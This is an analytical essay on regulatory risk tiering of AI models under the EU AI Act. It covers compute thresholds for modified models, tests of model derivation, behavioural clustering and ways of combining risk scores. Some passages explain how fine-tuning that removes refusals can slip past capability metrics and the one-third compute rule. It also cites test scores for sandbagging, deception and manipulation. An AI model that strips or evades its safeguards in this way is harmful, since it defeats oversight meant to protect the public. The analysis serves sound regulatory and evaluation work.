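Suppose somebody downloads a model and fine-tunes it to comply with every request. The fine-tuning doesn't add chemistry knowledge or improve the model's reasoning. If testers measured the original's abilities without letting refusals lower its scores, as they should, the L1 distance between the two models will be close to zero.

CAPA may not detect the change either. Neither version refuses ordinary questions, and on dangerous ones the calculation can remove the difference. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend dividing the probability of each option by the total for all the options, to exclude anything else the model might have written. Suppose that, when asked about a toxin, the original has a 90% chance of beginning a refusal, an 8% chance of choosing A and a 2% chance of choosing another option. Dividing by the total raises the probability of A to 80%.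 The modified model never refuses and chooses A 80% of the time, so the two appear to agree as closely as they would if the model had not been modified.

The risk could be much higher without safeguards. In the earlier example of expected harm, each attempt at misuse had a 5% chance of getting through. Removing the safeguards raises that chance to 100%, so expected harm rises twentyfold if nothing else changes.

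Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it to future work. They also set no threshold for any of their measures. They consider setting thresholds mainly a policy choice, which would benefit from data on how many modified models would need a new classification under each possible threshold.

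In the meantime, a tester can give both versions the same few hundred harmful requests. If the original complies with 10 out of 500 and the modified model with 480, there is little doubt that the modification weakened the model's refusals. It would be better to keep this result separate from the L1 distance, because combining them would require deciding how many points of logical reasoning a refusal is worth.

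Whether the modified model needs a higher tier depends on what the first assessment covered. Under the Code of Practice, the provider of a systemic-risk model has to consider versions with few or no safeguards, so the first assessment should already cover a copy without refusals. If the provider relied on refusals that anyone could remove, the original was probably already in too low a tier. For models below the systemic-risk class, quite possibly nobody has tested a version without safeguards.

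### The Commission's one-third rule

The European Commission has adopted a proxy based on training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. The European Commission gives two substitutes for modifiers that can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it:

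| Situation | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| Original compute known or possible to estimate | One-third of that amount |
| Unknown, and the original has systemic risk | One-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Unknown, and the original does not have systemic risk | One-third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach that, a company would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. When it published the guidelines, the European Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion and described it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

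The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would apply to a company that fine-tuned a large model on a modest dataset but not to one that fine-tuned a small model on the same dataset.

The substitute thresholds are usually stricter than the main rule. One-third of the compute used to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the corresponding substitute. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model of that size would become a provider only if it could not know or estimate the original model's training compute. Original developers can therefore spare their customers some duties by publishing their training compute.

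A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data. But if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models, including evaluation and security.

### Changes by the original provider

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. If a provider trains its own model further, before or after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The draft guidelines would have treated a provider's own modification above 3 × 10^21 FLOP as a distinct model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final version dropped this rule, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

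The model's class can still change later. A provider whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP must track its total compute and notify the Commission if further training will take it above that threshold. A provider that has persuaded the Commission to remove its model from the systemic-risk class must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. For example, if the Commission accepted that a model was well behind the leading models, and another year of training closed the gap, the model could return to the systemic-risk class.

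Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its parameters, which can make it unclear who has modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the parameters may be an important factor in such cases. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes separate guidance from the AI Office, under which responsibility may shift depending on the extent of the modification and who has operational control over the resulting system.

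Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, while the Commission's page gives 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown reports no change to the one-third rule, but a company close to that threshold should check the Commission's current text.

### How well compute predicts a change in behaviour

The Commission bases the one-third figure on an "expectation" that a modification of this size will change the model significantly. The guidelines cite no experiments that support one-third over, say, one-tenth. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that empirical studies are needed to establish how the size of a modification relates to the change in the model.

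Two of Erben and colleagues' examples suggest that the one-third threshold is too high to catch every important change. The small model that improved greatly at mathematics needed only about 2% more compute. Post-training made up 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, which is about a quarter as much as the training before it used. An outside company that did the same work on DeepSeek's base model would have turned it into a reasoning model without becoming its provider under the indicative criterion.

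Removing refusals takes far less compute. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual formula, and the one-third threshold is 500,000 times higher. Removing an ability is generally much easier than adding one, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, and the same is probably true of removing a restraint. Quantisation can also change how a model behaves, and it can be done without any training.

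How much a given amount of compute changes a model also depends on the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method, trains small sets of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it uses less compute than adjusting every parameter. Two companies could therefore use different amounts of compute to produce much the same change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how researchers could test whether the strength of an alteration is a good proxy for how far it moves a model's capability profile. They would apply one method, such as quantisation, to several models at varying strengths and measure how far each profile moved. If strength reliably predicted distance, a regulator could translate a threshold on distance into a threshold on strength. The paper's example uses GPT-2 and two other models with at most 7 billion parameters, which would keep the experiment inexpensive,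 but a regulator would want to repeat it on much larger models before relying on the result. The experiment would also have to measure propensities, because removing refusals would barely change a capability profile.

Several small modifications can also add up to a large one without any of them triggering the rule. If two companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original training compute, the final model has been trained with 60% more compute than the original, but neither company has exceeded the threshold. Comparing the final model with the original would show the combined effect.

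The Commission does not have to apply the one-third rule mechanically, because the guidelines call it indicative. The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, including in its systemic risk. One can therefore reasonably argue that a company becomes a provider if it strips the safeguards from a very capable model, however little compute this takes. The FAQ weakens that argument by describing the one-third rule as if it were the only way to become a provider, though it also says that each case needs its own assessment. A sensible approach would be to keep the rule as an automatic trigger and to require a short test of refusals and dangerous abilities for smaller modifications of the most capable models.

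### Establishing that one model derives from another

The one-third rule works only if the regulator knows which model the company started from. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model that was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than a third of the original compute, so the company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model. If it claimed to have trained the model from scratch, it would report only 5 × 10^24 FLOP and appear to be well below the systemic-risk threshold.

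Training records are the simplest evidence of whether one model was derived from another. If they are unavailable, an inspector who has both models' parameters can compare the two sets. Networks normally start training from random values, so two trained separately will have very different parameters even if they give similar answers. A fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its parent. Low-rank adaptation leaves an especially clear trace, because the difference between the original and adapted weight matrices has low rank. Someone hiding the copying could reorder the units inside the network without changing its answers, so the inspector has to match up the two models' units before comparing parameters.

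Distillation leaves no such trace, because the student learns from the teacher's answers and can have entirely different parameters. The inspector can then examine only behaviour, as when a company offers its model only through a website. High agreement between two models is not enough to show that one derives from the other. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

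A fairer test also compares the suspected copy with unrelated models of similar ability. With 99 of these, the alleged parent would agree most closely with the copy by chance only once in 100 times, if it were no more likely than the others to resemble it. But developers who train on much the same data may independently produce similar models, so the inspector should choose comparison models trained on similar data where possible.

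A developer can also prepare for such disputes by training its model, before release, to give an odd reply to a secret prompt. If another company's model gives the same reply, it is probably not a coincidence. A different reply is much weaker evidence, because later training may have erased the original response.

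## Clustering models by how they behave

Checking whether one model derives from another means comparing two models, and 40 models make 780 pairs. A regulator who wants to know which of them behave alike therefore needs a way to compare them all at once. A clustering algorithm does this by grouping models whose behaviour is similar.

Software can run a clustering algorithm in seconds. Most of the work is choosing which prompts to use, how to turn responses into numbers, how to measure distance, which algorithm to run, how many groups to form and what to call them. Different choices can put the same models into different groups.

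### From prompts to distances

The groups can only reflect behaviour that the prompts bring out. A set of maths questions won't separate a model that refuses to discuss toxins from one that explains how to make them. The choice of prompts matters even among tests of refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often models gave harmful help on several sets of prompts. Baichuan2-7B did so 13.5% of the time on one set and 2.0% on another, while Airavata-7B did so 11.7% and 8.7% of the time. An analyst who used only the first set would think the two models about equally safe.

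The way the analyst presents a prompt matters too. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models near-empty prompts such as "Let's break this down", without the usual formatting that marks text as a message from a user. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27% of the time, and Meta's Llama models wrote literature more often than anything else. With the formatting restored, models often just asked what the user wanted. These topic preferences are also weak evidence of ability. The GPT-OSS models hardly ever wrote about law, but they are not necessarily worse than the others at legal tests.

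The next step is to turn the responses into numbers. One way is to mark each response, for example as a refusal or as harmful help, and calculate a rate for each model. The analyst has to choose a marking rule, and the rate loses whatever that rule ignores. A simple refusal rate, for instance, would not show whether a response was more or less harmful than its prompt. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, rated the severity of both and found that 61% of responses were less harmful than the prompt, 36% equally harmful and 3% more harmful.

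The other common method uses an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate network produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding keeps more information about the response than a mark does, but the individual numbers are hard to interpret. Two responses may also have similar embeddings because they share a topic or tone, even if their effects on safety differ.

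The analyst then needs a way to measure the distance between models. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two models' lists of measurements. The measurement with the largest spread influences it most, so analysts often standardise first by subtracting each measurement's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every measurement equal influence, including any that have nothing to do with risk. Correlation distance, usually 1 minus the correlation between two models' scores, compares the pattern of the scores and ignores their overall level. For multiple-choice answers, the analyst could use 1 minus CAPA, the chance-adjusted measure of agreement.

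### From distances to groups

The k-means algorithm sorts models into *k* groups, a number the analyst chooses. It places *k* centres among the models, assigns each model to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its models, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It aims to minimise the sum of the squared distances between models and their centres, which favours compact groups. A run can settle on a worse solution if the starting centres are poorly placed. *TRACE* (2026), which clustered work activities rather than models, reran k-means from three other random starts, and only 71% to 72% of the items stayed in their original family.

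Hierarchical clustering starts with each model in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. This produces a tree, called a dendrogram, that records the distance at which each merge happened. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the groups. The analyst has to define the distance between two groups as well as between two models. Average linkage uses the average distance over all pairs with one model in each group. Single linkage uses only the distance between the closest pair, so it can build long chains in which each model resembles the next but the two ends have little in common.

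To choose the number of groups, analysts often use the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means the model is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The analyst tries several values of *k* and picks the one with the highest average score.

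A fairly high silhouette does not prove that there are real groups. If a very large number of models were spread evenly along a line from weakest to strongest, with no gaps, cutting the line in the middle would still produce an average silhouette of about 0.63. *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data* (2026), a study of business-style event records, obtained 0.58 on data designed to have no groups.

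AI models' abilities tend to rise together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, clustered 409 model configurations by their benchmark results. Three algorithms all performed best with two groups, with silhouette scores between 0.47 and 0.50. One group had 302 older, weaker configurations and the other had 107 newer, stronger ones. Zhu interprets the groups as tiers of overall capability. They may well be useful as tiers, but the silhouette scores are little evidence of a natural gap between them, and a second method of choosing the number of groups was inconclusive. A threshold on overall capability would serve much the same purpose and be easier to explain.

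Two-dimensional maps can also make groups look clearer than they are. An earlier study reported that language models' metaphors for time formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected new metaphors from 15 models on 12 topics and found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic, depending on the algorithm and settings. Two-dimensional maps of their data captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. When they labelled the time metaphors by content, 80.5% of the responses used a river and 13.6% a weaver, so one metaphor dominated and many others were less common.

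The purpose of the grouping can justify choosing a number of groups other than the one with the best score. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) divided 50,895 accounts that create crypto tokens into four groups, although two groups had the highest silhouette score, because using two would have merged strategies it was meant to compare. As is usual, it named the groups after forming them, based on their typical features. The names are therefore the analyst's interpretation, since the algorithm only assigns items to groups.

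### A worked example with four models

Suppose a tester has measured how often each of four models complies with harmful requests and how long its responses are on average:

| Model | Harmful-compliance rate | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 300 words |
| B | 4% | 900 words |
| C | 40% | 320 words |
| D | 42% | 880 words |

Anyone worried about misuse would put A with B and C with D. But the raw Euclidean distance between A and B is

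√((2 − 4)² + (300 − 900)²) ≈ 600

while the distance between A and C is only

√((2 − 40)² + (300 − 320)²) ≈ 43

A difference of 38 percentage points in compliance counts for less than a difference of 40 words. Clustering on the raw numbers therefore groups by length, pairing A with C and B with D.

To standardise, the tester divides by the standard deviations, about 19 percentage points for compliance and 290 words for length. (Subtracting the averages does not affect the distances.)

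| Pair | Raw distance | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 600.0 | 2.07 |
| A and C | 42.9 | 2.00 |
| A and D | 581.4 | 2.90 |
| B and C | 581.1 | 2.75 |
| B and D | 42.9 | 2.00 |
| C and D | 560.0 | 1.93 |

C and D are now the closest pair, so hierarchical clustering merges them first. Under average linkage, A's distance to the new group is the average of 2.00 and 2.90, or 2.45, and B's is the average of 2.75 and 2.00, or about 2.38. A and B are 2.07 apart, so they merge next, and the tester gets the two pairs that match the compliance rates.

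Single linkage also starts by merging C and D, but then measures A's distance to the group by its nearest member, C, which is 2.00 away. B is also 2.00 from its nearest member, D. Both distances are smaller than the 2.07 between A and B, so A and B each join C and D rather than each other. The two distances are exactly equal because each pair differs by 38 percentage points and 20 words. If the tester asks for two groups, the software breaks the tie arbitrarily, leaving either A or B alone.

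K-means gives yet another result. It minimises the sum of squared distances to the centres, which is 4.01 if the models are paired by compliance and 3.99 if they are paired by length. It should therefore pair them by length, even on the standardised data, though an unlucky start could leave them paired by compliance.

The results are this fragile because standardising gave length and compliance equal weight, and the four models sit close to the corners of a square. No pairing is clearly better on the numbers alone, so the choice depends on the tester's purpose. If the tester wants to find models that help with harmful requests, the simplest solution is to leave length out. All three methods then pair A with B and C with D.

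### Thirty-two models and 10,000 prompts

In August 2026, Qiao, Ding and Fan published a much larger study, *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*. They gave the same 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral), turned each response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and compared the models in three ways.

The first and simplest distance is the Euclidean distance between two models' embeddings for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Two models are close if they usually respond to the same prompt in similar ways.

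The second distance starts from the same 10,000 distances for each pair of models. It uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these distances that varies most across pairs, and gives each pair a single score on that combination. Prompts whose distances vary most across pairs have the most influence on the score.

The third, called Gromov–Wasserstein, measures how different each model's responses are from one another, then looks for the best match between the two models' patterns of differences. It is a bit like comparing two maps by the distances between towns, without knowing which town is which or which way is north. Two models could be close on this measure even if their responses to any given prompt were quite different. The calculation takes a lot of computation, so Qiao and colleagues used only 256 prompts for it.

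| Distance | Models whose nearest neighbour is from the same family | Rank correlation with the first distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | 21 of 32 | 1.00 |
| Compressed score | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

If nearest neighbours were random, only about 5 of the 32 would come from the same family, so models in the same family do behave alike on all three measures. But the families don't form tight clusters. In the hierarchical tree for the first distance, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-72B split off first, and several later groups mix models from different companies.

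Newer models tend to be closer to other companies' models. The correlation between a model's release date and its average distance to models in other families is about −0.52, so release date accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. GPT-2, from 2019, is the oldest model and by far the most distant, so it probably strengthens the correlation. Qiao and colleagues found the same downward trend with all three distance measures, and again when they recalculated the first using three other embedding networks, but they do not claim to know the cause.

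If companies' models are converging, a regulator can learn more about one company's model by testing another's, but a failure in one is also more likely to appear in several. This study doesn't show whether that applies to dangerous failures, because its prompts come from 13 public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, reading and programming, none of which tests refusals. The two closest models in the study were GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2022, and GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025. The newer one is considerably more capable, so giving them the same tier because they are close on the map would be a mistake.

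### Eighteen models as graders

Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, clustered 18 models by how they marked homework. Each model marked 6,081 students' answers from an introductory programming course as incorrect (0), almost correct (0.5) or correct (1). He used hierarchical clustering, with the distance between two models defined as 1 − ρ, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between their marks.

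He reports six clusters. Five follow the developers fairly closely, with separate groups for GPT-5, the other GPT models, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. The sixth contains two outliers, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A separate k-means analysis of how often each model gave each mark also worked best with six groups, with a silhouette score of about 0.5. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from a single kind of task.

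The clusters seem plausible, but their descriptions do not. Jukiewicz describes them in terms of strict and lenient marking, and several descriptions conflict with the totals in his own results:

| Description of the cluster or model | Example | Share of 0, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: mostly 1, very few 0 | GPT-5 | 48%, 22%, 30% |
| Gemini: predominantly 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49%, 22%, 29% |
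| Claude: 1 more often than 0.5 or 0 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47%, 23%, 30% |
| DeepSeek: frequent 0.5 | DeepSeek Reasoner | 59%, 13%, 28% |
| Outlier: mostly 0.5, avoids 1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21%, 36%, 43% |

GPT-5 failed far more answers than it passed, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave full marks more often than any other model.

A correlation distance couldn't have supported these descriptions of models as strict or lenient markers. Suppose one model gives four answers 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Their rank correlation is perfect, so the distance between them is zero, even though the first marks every answer 0.5 lower. Separating strict markers from lenient ones requires a distance that takes the level of the marks into account.

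Jukiewicz says the k-means groups were consistent with the tree, but this is hard to reconcile with the marks, at least for the outliers. GPT-4.1 nano failed 69% of the answers and Claude 3.5 Haiku only 21%. Measured by how often they used each mark, GPT-4.1 nano is more than four times as far from Claude 3.5 Haiku as from GPT-5 nano.

The outlier cluster is also a good warning against reading quality into a group. Jukiewicz compared each model's marks with the teachers', using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest agreement of all 18 models, 0.47, and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest, 0.20. These two were also the worst at matching the majority of the models. If the teachers are right, being unusual was good in one case and bad in the other. (The teachers may not always be right, as Jukiewicz points out, since they get tired and can be too generous.)

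### Wording and refusals

*HarmChip* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a study of hardware security, grouped models by the wording of their responses and labelled the three groups refusal-oriented, intermediate and high-compliance. These labels sound much more like risk tiers than the graders' labels did.

Similar wording is only limited evidence that two models behave alike. Refusals often repeat the same few phrases, so a model that refuses nearly everything will probably sound different from one that seldom refuses. But a model can decline to design an attack and then explain how to defend against it, using much the same technical vocabulary as a model that helped the attacker. Another model may agree to help but write confident nonsense, so its answer sounds compliant even though it is useless. Two models that refuse equally often may also sound different because one apologises at length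 and the other refuses in a single sentence.

The analyst has to count refusals to justify the word "refusal", and someone also has to check whether the models' help would work before treating "high compliance" as a danger. It is then simpler to sort the models directly by those measurements than by vocabulary.

### What clusters are good for

The most practical use of clusters is to decide which models to test. A regulator that sorts 40 models into eight groups can start with one from each, as Caputo and colleagues suggested for old models and new techniques. It should also test both a typical member of each group and the one furthest from the centre, where the assumption of similarity is weakest.

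Clusters can also help estimate a new model's scores from those of models that behave like it. *ProEval* (2026) tried this and made no estimate when fewer than three suitable models were available. That happened in 17 of 78 experiments, and the average error fell by about 30%. A regulator could adopt the same rule and fully test any model with too few close neighbours.

Such a model may be an outlier. Outliers deserve attention because nobody can safely infer much about them from other models, but they are not necessarily dangerous. GPT-2 was the most distant model in Qiao and colleagues' study, probably mainly because it is old and weak.

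A third use is finding weaknesses that several models share. *BioTIER* (2026) tested whether 52 models refused high-risk biology requests. Four Claude models did best, but most of the requests they wrongly allowed were on one theme, which the study does not name. If a tester finds a gap like this in one model, the others in its cluster are the obvious ones to check next.

None of these uses requires the groups to be real types of model. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) selected a varied panel of models to make predictions and used clusters to stop a large set of similar models from dominating the panel. The paper explicitly did not treat the clusters as real types. This approach is sensible for regulators too, but they should still check, for example with resampling tests, that the groups do not depend on a few prompts.

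### When a cluster can become a tier

A clustering algorithm does not rank the groups it produces. If it labels them 1, 2 and 3, the numbers are arbitrary. To turn the groups into risk tiers, someone has to measure the harm their members could do and show that it differs between groups. Jukiewicz's outlier cluster would fail this test if the harm were bad marking, because it contains both the best and the worst model by the teachers' standard.

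The measure of harm has to come from outside the clustering. If the analyst groups models by compliance rate and then reports that the groups have different compliance rates, that is true by construction. Nor is the compliance rate enough to measure harm. In the four-model example, suppose that 20% of model A's harmful responses would really help an attacker, against 0.2% of model C's. A complies with 2% of harmful requests and C with 40%, so the chance of useful help per request is

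A: 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%

C: 0.40 × 0.002 = 0.08%

BioTIER's refusal scores run from 5.6% to 96.4% and separate models well, but the model that refuses almost everything is five times as dangerous per request. A regulator would therefore have to combine the scores with a test of what each model knows before using them to order groups by risk.

For clusters to save testing, harm also has to vary less within groups than between them. If a group of ten contains one dangerous model and the regulator tests one member at random, it has a 90% chance of missing the danger. Testing three members only reduces this to 70%. The regulator has to establish that models in the same group are similarly harmful by thoroughly testing several members of at least a few groups.

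Clusters are useful for tiering in the common case where a regulator can test only some models and has to infer the rest. If it measured the harm for every model, it would not need clusters, because it could set tier thresholds directly on the harm measure. A cautious rule would give every model in a cluster the highest tier that any tested member has reached, and let a developer who objects pay for a separate test.

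## Combining several criteria into one tier

A model can be close to the frontier in training compute, mediocre at virology, badly behaved in tests and extremely popular. Each of these might put it in a different tier, but the developer needs a single set of requirements. A regulator can assign the highest tier that any criterion indicates, calculate a weighted average, require two criteria to be met together, or leave the decision to someone's overall judgement.

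### Two models and four rules

Suppose a regulator scores two models from 0 to 100 in each of the four risk areas that the Code of Practice requires providers to consider. A higher score means more risk.

| Area | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 90 | 45 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 20 | 45 |
| Harmful manipulation | 20 | 45 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 45 |
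| Average | 37.5 | 45 |
| Highest | 90 | 45 |

An average ranks Y higher, and the highest-level rule ranks X higher. Only Y reaches the higher tier if the threshold is an average above 40, while only X does if the threshold is 60 in any one area. A rule with two triggers might require more than 40 in both cyber offence and loss of control, because a model that is good at hacking and hard to control is especially dangerous. Only Y would meet that rule. Somebody using overall judgement could decide either way.

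The right choice depends on how the scores relate to expected harm. The average ranks Y above X, with 180 points in total against 150, and this order is correct if a point stands for the same expected harm in every area. Test scores rarely have this property. If expected harm doubled with every 10 points, X would be about 23 times as dangerous as Y in cyber offence and nearly six times as dangerous across all four areas combined.

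The regulator could keep the average and give cyber offence more weight. X overtakes Y once that weight exceeds about 36%, if the other three areas share the rest equally. But the next model might score 90 in biology instead, and the regulator can't give each of the four areas more than 36%.

Adding an area with a low score also lowers an average. If the regulator adds a fifth area and X scores 20 there, X's average falls to 34, although X is no safer than before. Under the highest-level rule, an extra area can raise a model's tier but never lower it.

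A geometric mean does not necessarily help. The geometric mean of the risk scores is about 29 for X and 45 for Y, so Y ranks as riskier by an even wider margin. If the regulator first subtracts each score from 100 to get a safety score, the geometric means are about 48 for X and 55 for Y, which makes X the less safe model. The ordinary average gives the same order either way. Anyone who uses a geometric mean has to decide whether one low risk score should sharply reduce a model's overall risk, or one low safety score should sharply reduce its overall safety.

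### Averages of real test results

Real models have uneven profiles too. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSight*, a set of open-source testing tools from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored 14 models on nine risk dimensions. Higher scores are safer here, and the overall score is the plain average of the nine. Only about 13 points separate the top model from the bottom one overall, but the gaps on single dimensions are often much larger:

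| Model | Overall | Manipulation | Sandbagging | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 74.9 | 1.1 | 69.3 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 33.3 | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 86.4 | 96.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62.1 | 11.1 | 71.8 | 58.9 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking came first overall but joint last on manipulation. If manipulation counted double, GPT-4o would be first and Kimi third. In separate tests of ordinary harmful content, Zhang and colleagues put Kimi in the lowest of four groups. Ranking models by an average can therefore put a model first while hiding a failure that a regulator would want to know about.

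Zhang and colleagues report that no model came first on more than two dimensions, which is true if only outright wins count. With ties included, GPT-4o came first on four, still fewer than half of the dimensions.

Taking each model's lowest raw score would not work well either. Manipulation was the lowest score for all 14 models, so the other eight dimensions would make no difference. Seven of the models scored between 27.8 and 33.3 on manipulation. Every score on this test is a multiple of one-ninetieth, which suggests 90 trials and a standard error of about 5 points, so the order of those seven could easily be chance.

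The regulator can avoid the problem by setting a separate cutoff for each dimension, converting each score into a tier, and then taking the highest tier. A hard test can have a lower cutoff than an easy one. The regulator also doesn't have to decide how many points of deception are worth one point of manipulation.

Averaging can also hide failures within a single test. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated deployment, with invented documents and some pressure to finish the task. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both had an average safety score of 72.4. When only the worst response to each item counted, Llama's score fell to 35.8 and Gemma's to 50.3.

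Someone trying to misuse a model can keep rewording a request until it works, so the worst response is usually the better guide to misuse. But the worst response tends to get worse as testers add more wordings, so the comparison is fair only if every model gets the same wordings. Even in their worst-case view, Emmerson and colleagues average the four risk areas to get the overall score, so a model like X could still look better than one like Y.

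### The highest tier on any axis

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, apply the highest-level rule to four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the domain where people use the system, and a combination of usage and safety. Each axis indicates one of three tiers, which they call learning, exploration and frontier. The system's tier is

*T* = max(*T*_capability, *T*_autonomy, *T*_domain, *T*_usage/safety)

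The autonomy scale runs from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only responds to prompts. At level 2 it carries out multi-step plans while a person checks it along the way. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. A rating of 3 or 4 counts towards placing a system in the frontier tier, even if its capabilities suggest the middle one.

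A small model that teaches accounting would probably be in the learning tier. If a company let the same model operate part of a financial market without supervision, its autonomy and domain would both indicate the frontier tier. Averaging the four axes could still put it in a middle tier because the model itself is weak.

The parameters are identical in both cases, so Toh and Jain's scheme sorts deployed systems more than models. Its tiers also determine who may use a system and on what terms, rather than how much testing its developer must do. The rule for combining axes would work for testing duties too, but a regulator would have to specify which deployments of a model it meant.

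A developer can't move a model to a lower tier by giving it a modest purpose. A frontier-level model offered for education stays in the frontier tier. Good safety evidence can widen access to a system within its tier. If evidence is missing, the system can be placed provisionally in the next tier up.

The main drawback of the highest-level rule is that false alarms accumulate. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly putting a harmless model in the higher tier, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 19% with four tests and 37% with nine. Repeating the test that raised the alarm would remove many of these errors if the repeat uses fresh questions.

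### Two triggers

Requiring two triggers increases the risk of missing a dangerous model. If each trigger misses 20% of dangerous models, independently of the other, a rule that requires both misses 36% of them, while a rule that accepts either misses 4%.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" framework for the EU's systemic-risk class. The triggers are high-impact capabilities and a harmful propensity that shows up on safety benchmarks. Vanschoren recommends classifying models on "a combination" of the two but does not make clear whether a model has to meet both.

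If a model had to meet both the capability and behavioural triggers to enter the class, an extremely capable model that behaved well in tests would stay out. This would conflict with Article 51, which makes high-impact capabilities sufficient. The Commission could require both triggers only when deciding whether to designate a model that does not already qualify by its capabilities.

If either trigger is enough to put a model in the class, many weaker models might be included. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether they resist dangerous or illegal requests. The threshold for the safety trigger would have to be fairly high to keep the class small.

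Vanschoren's testing procedure is clearer. Every general-purpose model would take cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model would go on to expensive safety tests if it exceeded the capability threshold, showed warning signs in the quick checks, or was meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis. Letting any one of these conditions suffice is reasonable when the only consequence is more testing. Requiring two kinds of evidence is easier to justify for a severe measure, such as taking a model off the market.

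The two triggers partly overlap, though. Vanschoren's example of a measure for loss of control, METR's time horizon, is itself a measure of capability. If a model passes both a general capability test and a time-horizon test, the regulator has learned much the same thing twice and still doesn't know how the model tends to behave.

### Annex XIII and overall judgement

The AI Act relies on overall judgement when the Commission designates a model as equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities. Better Regulation's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) and the copy of the Act hosted by the Future of Life Institute give the criteria that the Commission "shall take into account":

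- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools
- the model's impact on the internal market due to its reach
- the number of registered end-users

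The Annex does not assign weights to its criteria. Giving one point for each criterion would be a mistake, because training compute already reflects the number of parameters and the amount of data. A large model would get three points mostly because of its size.

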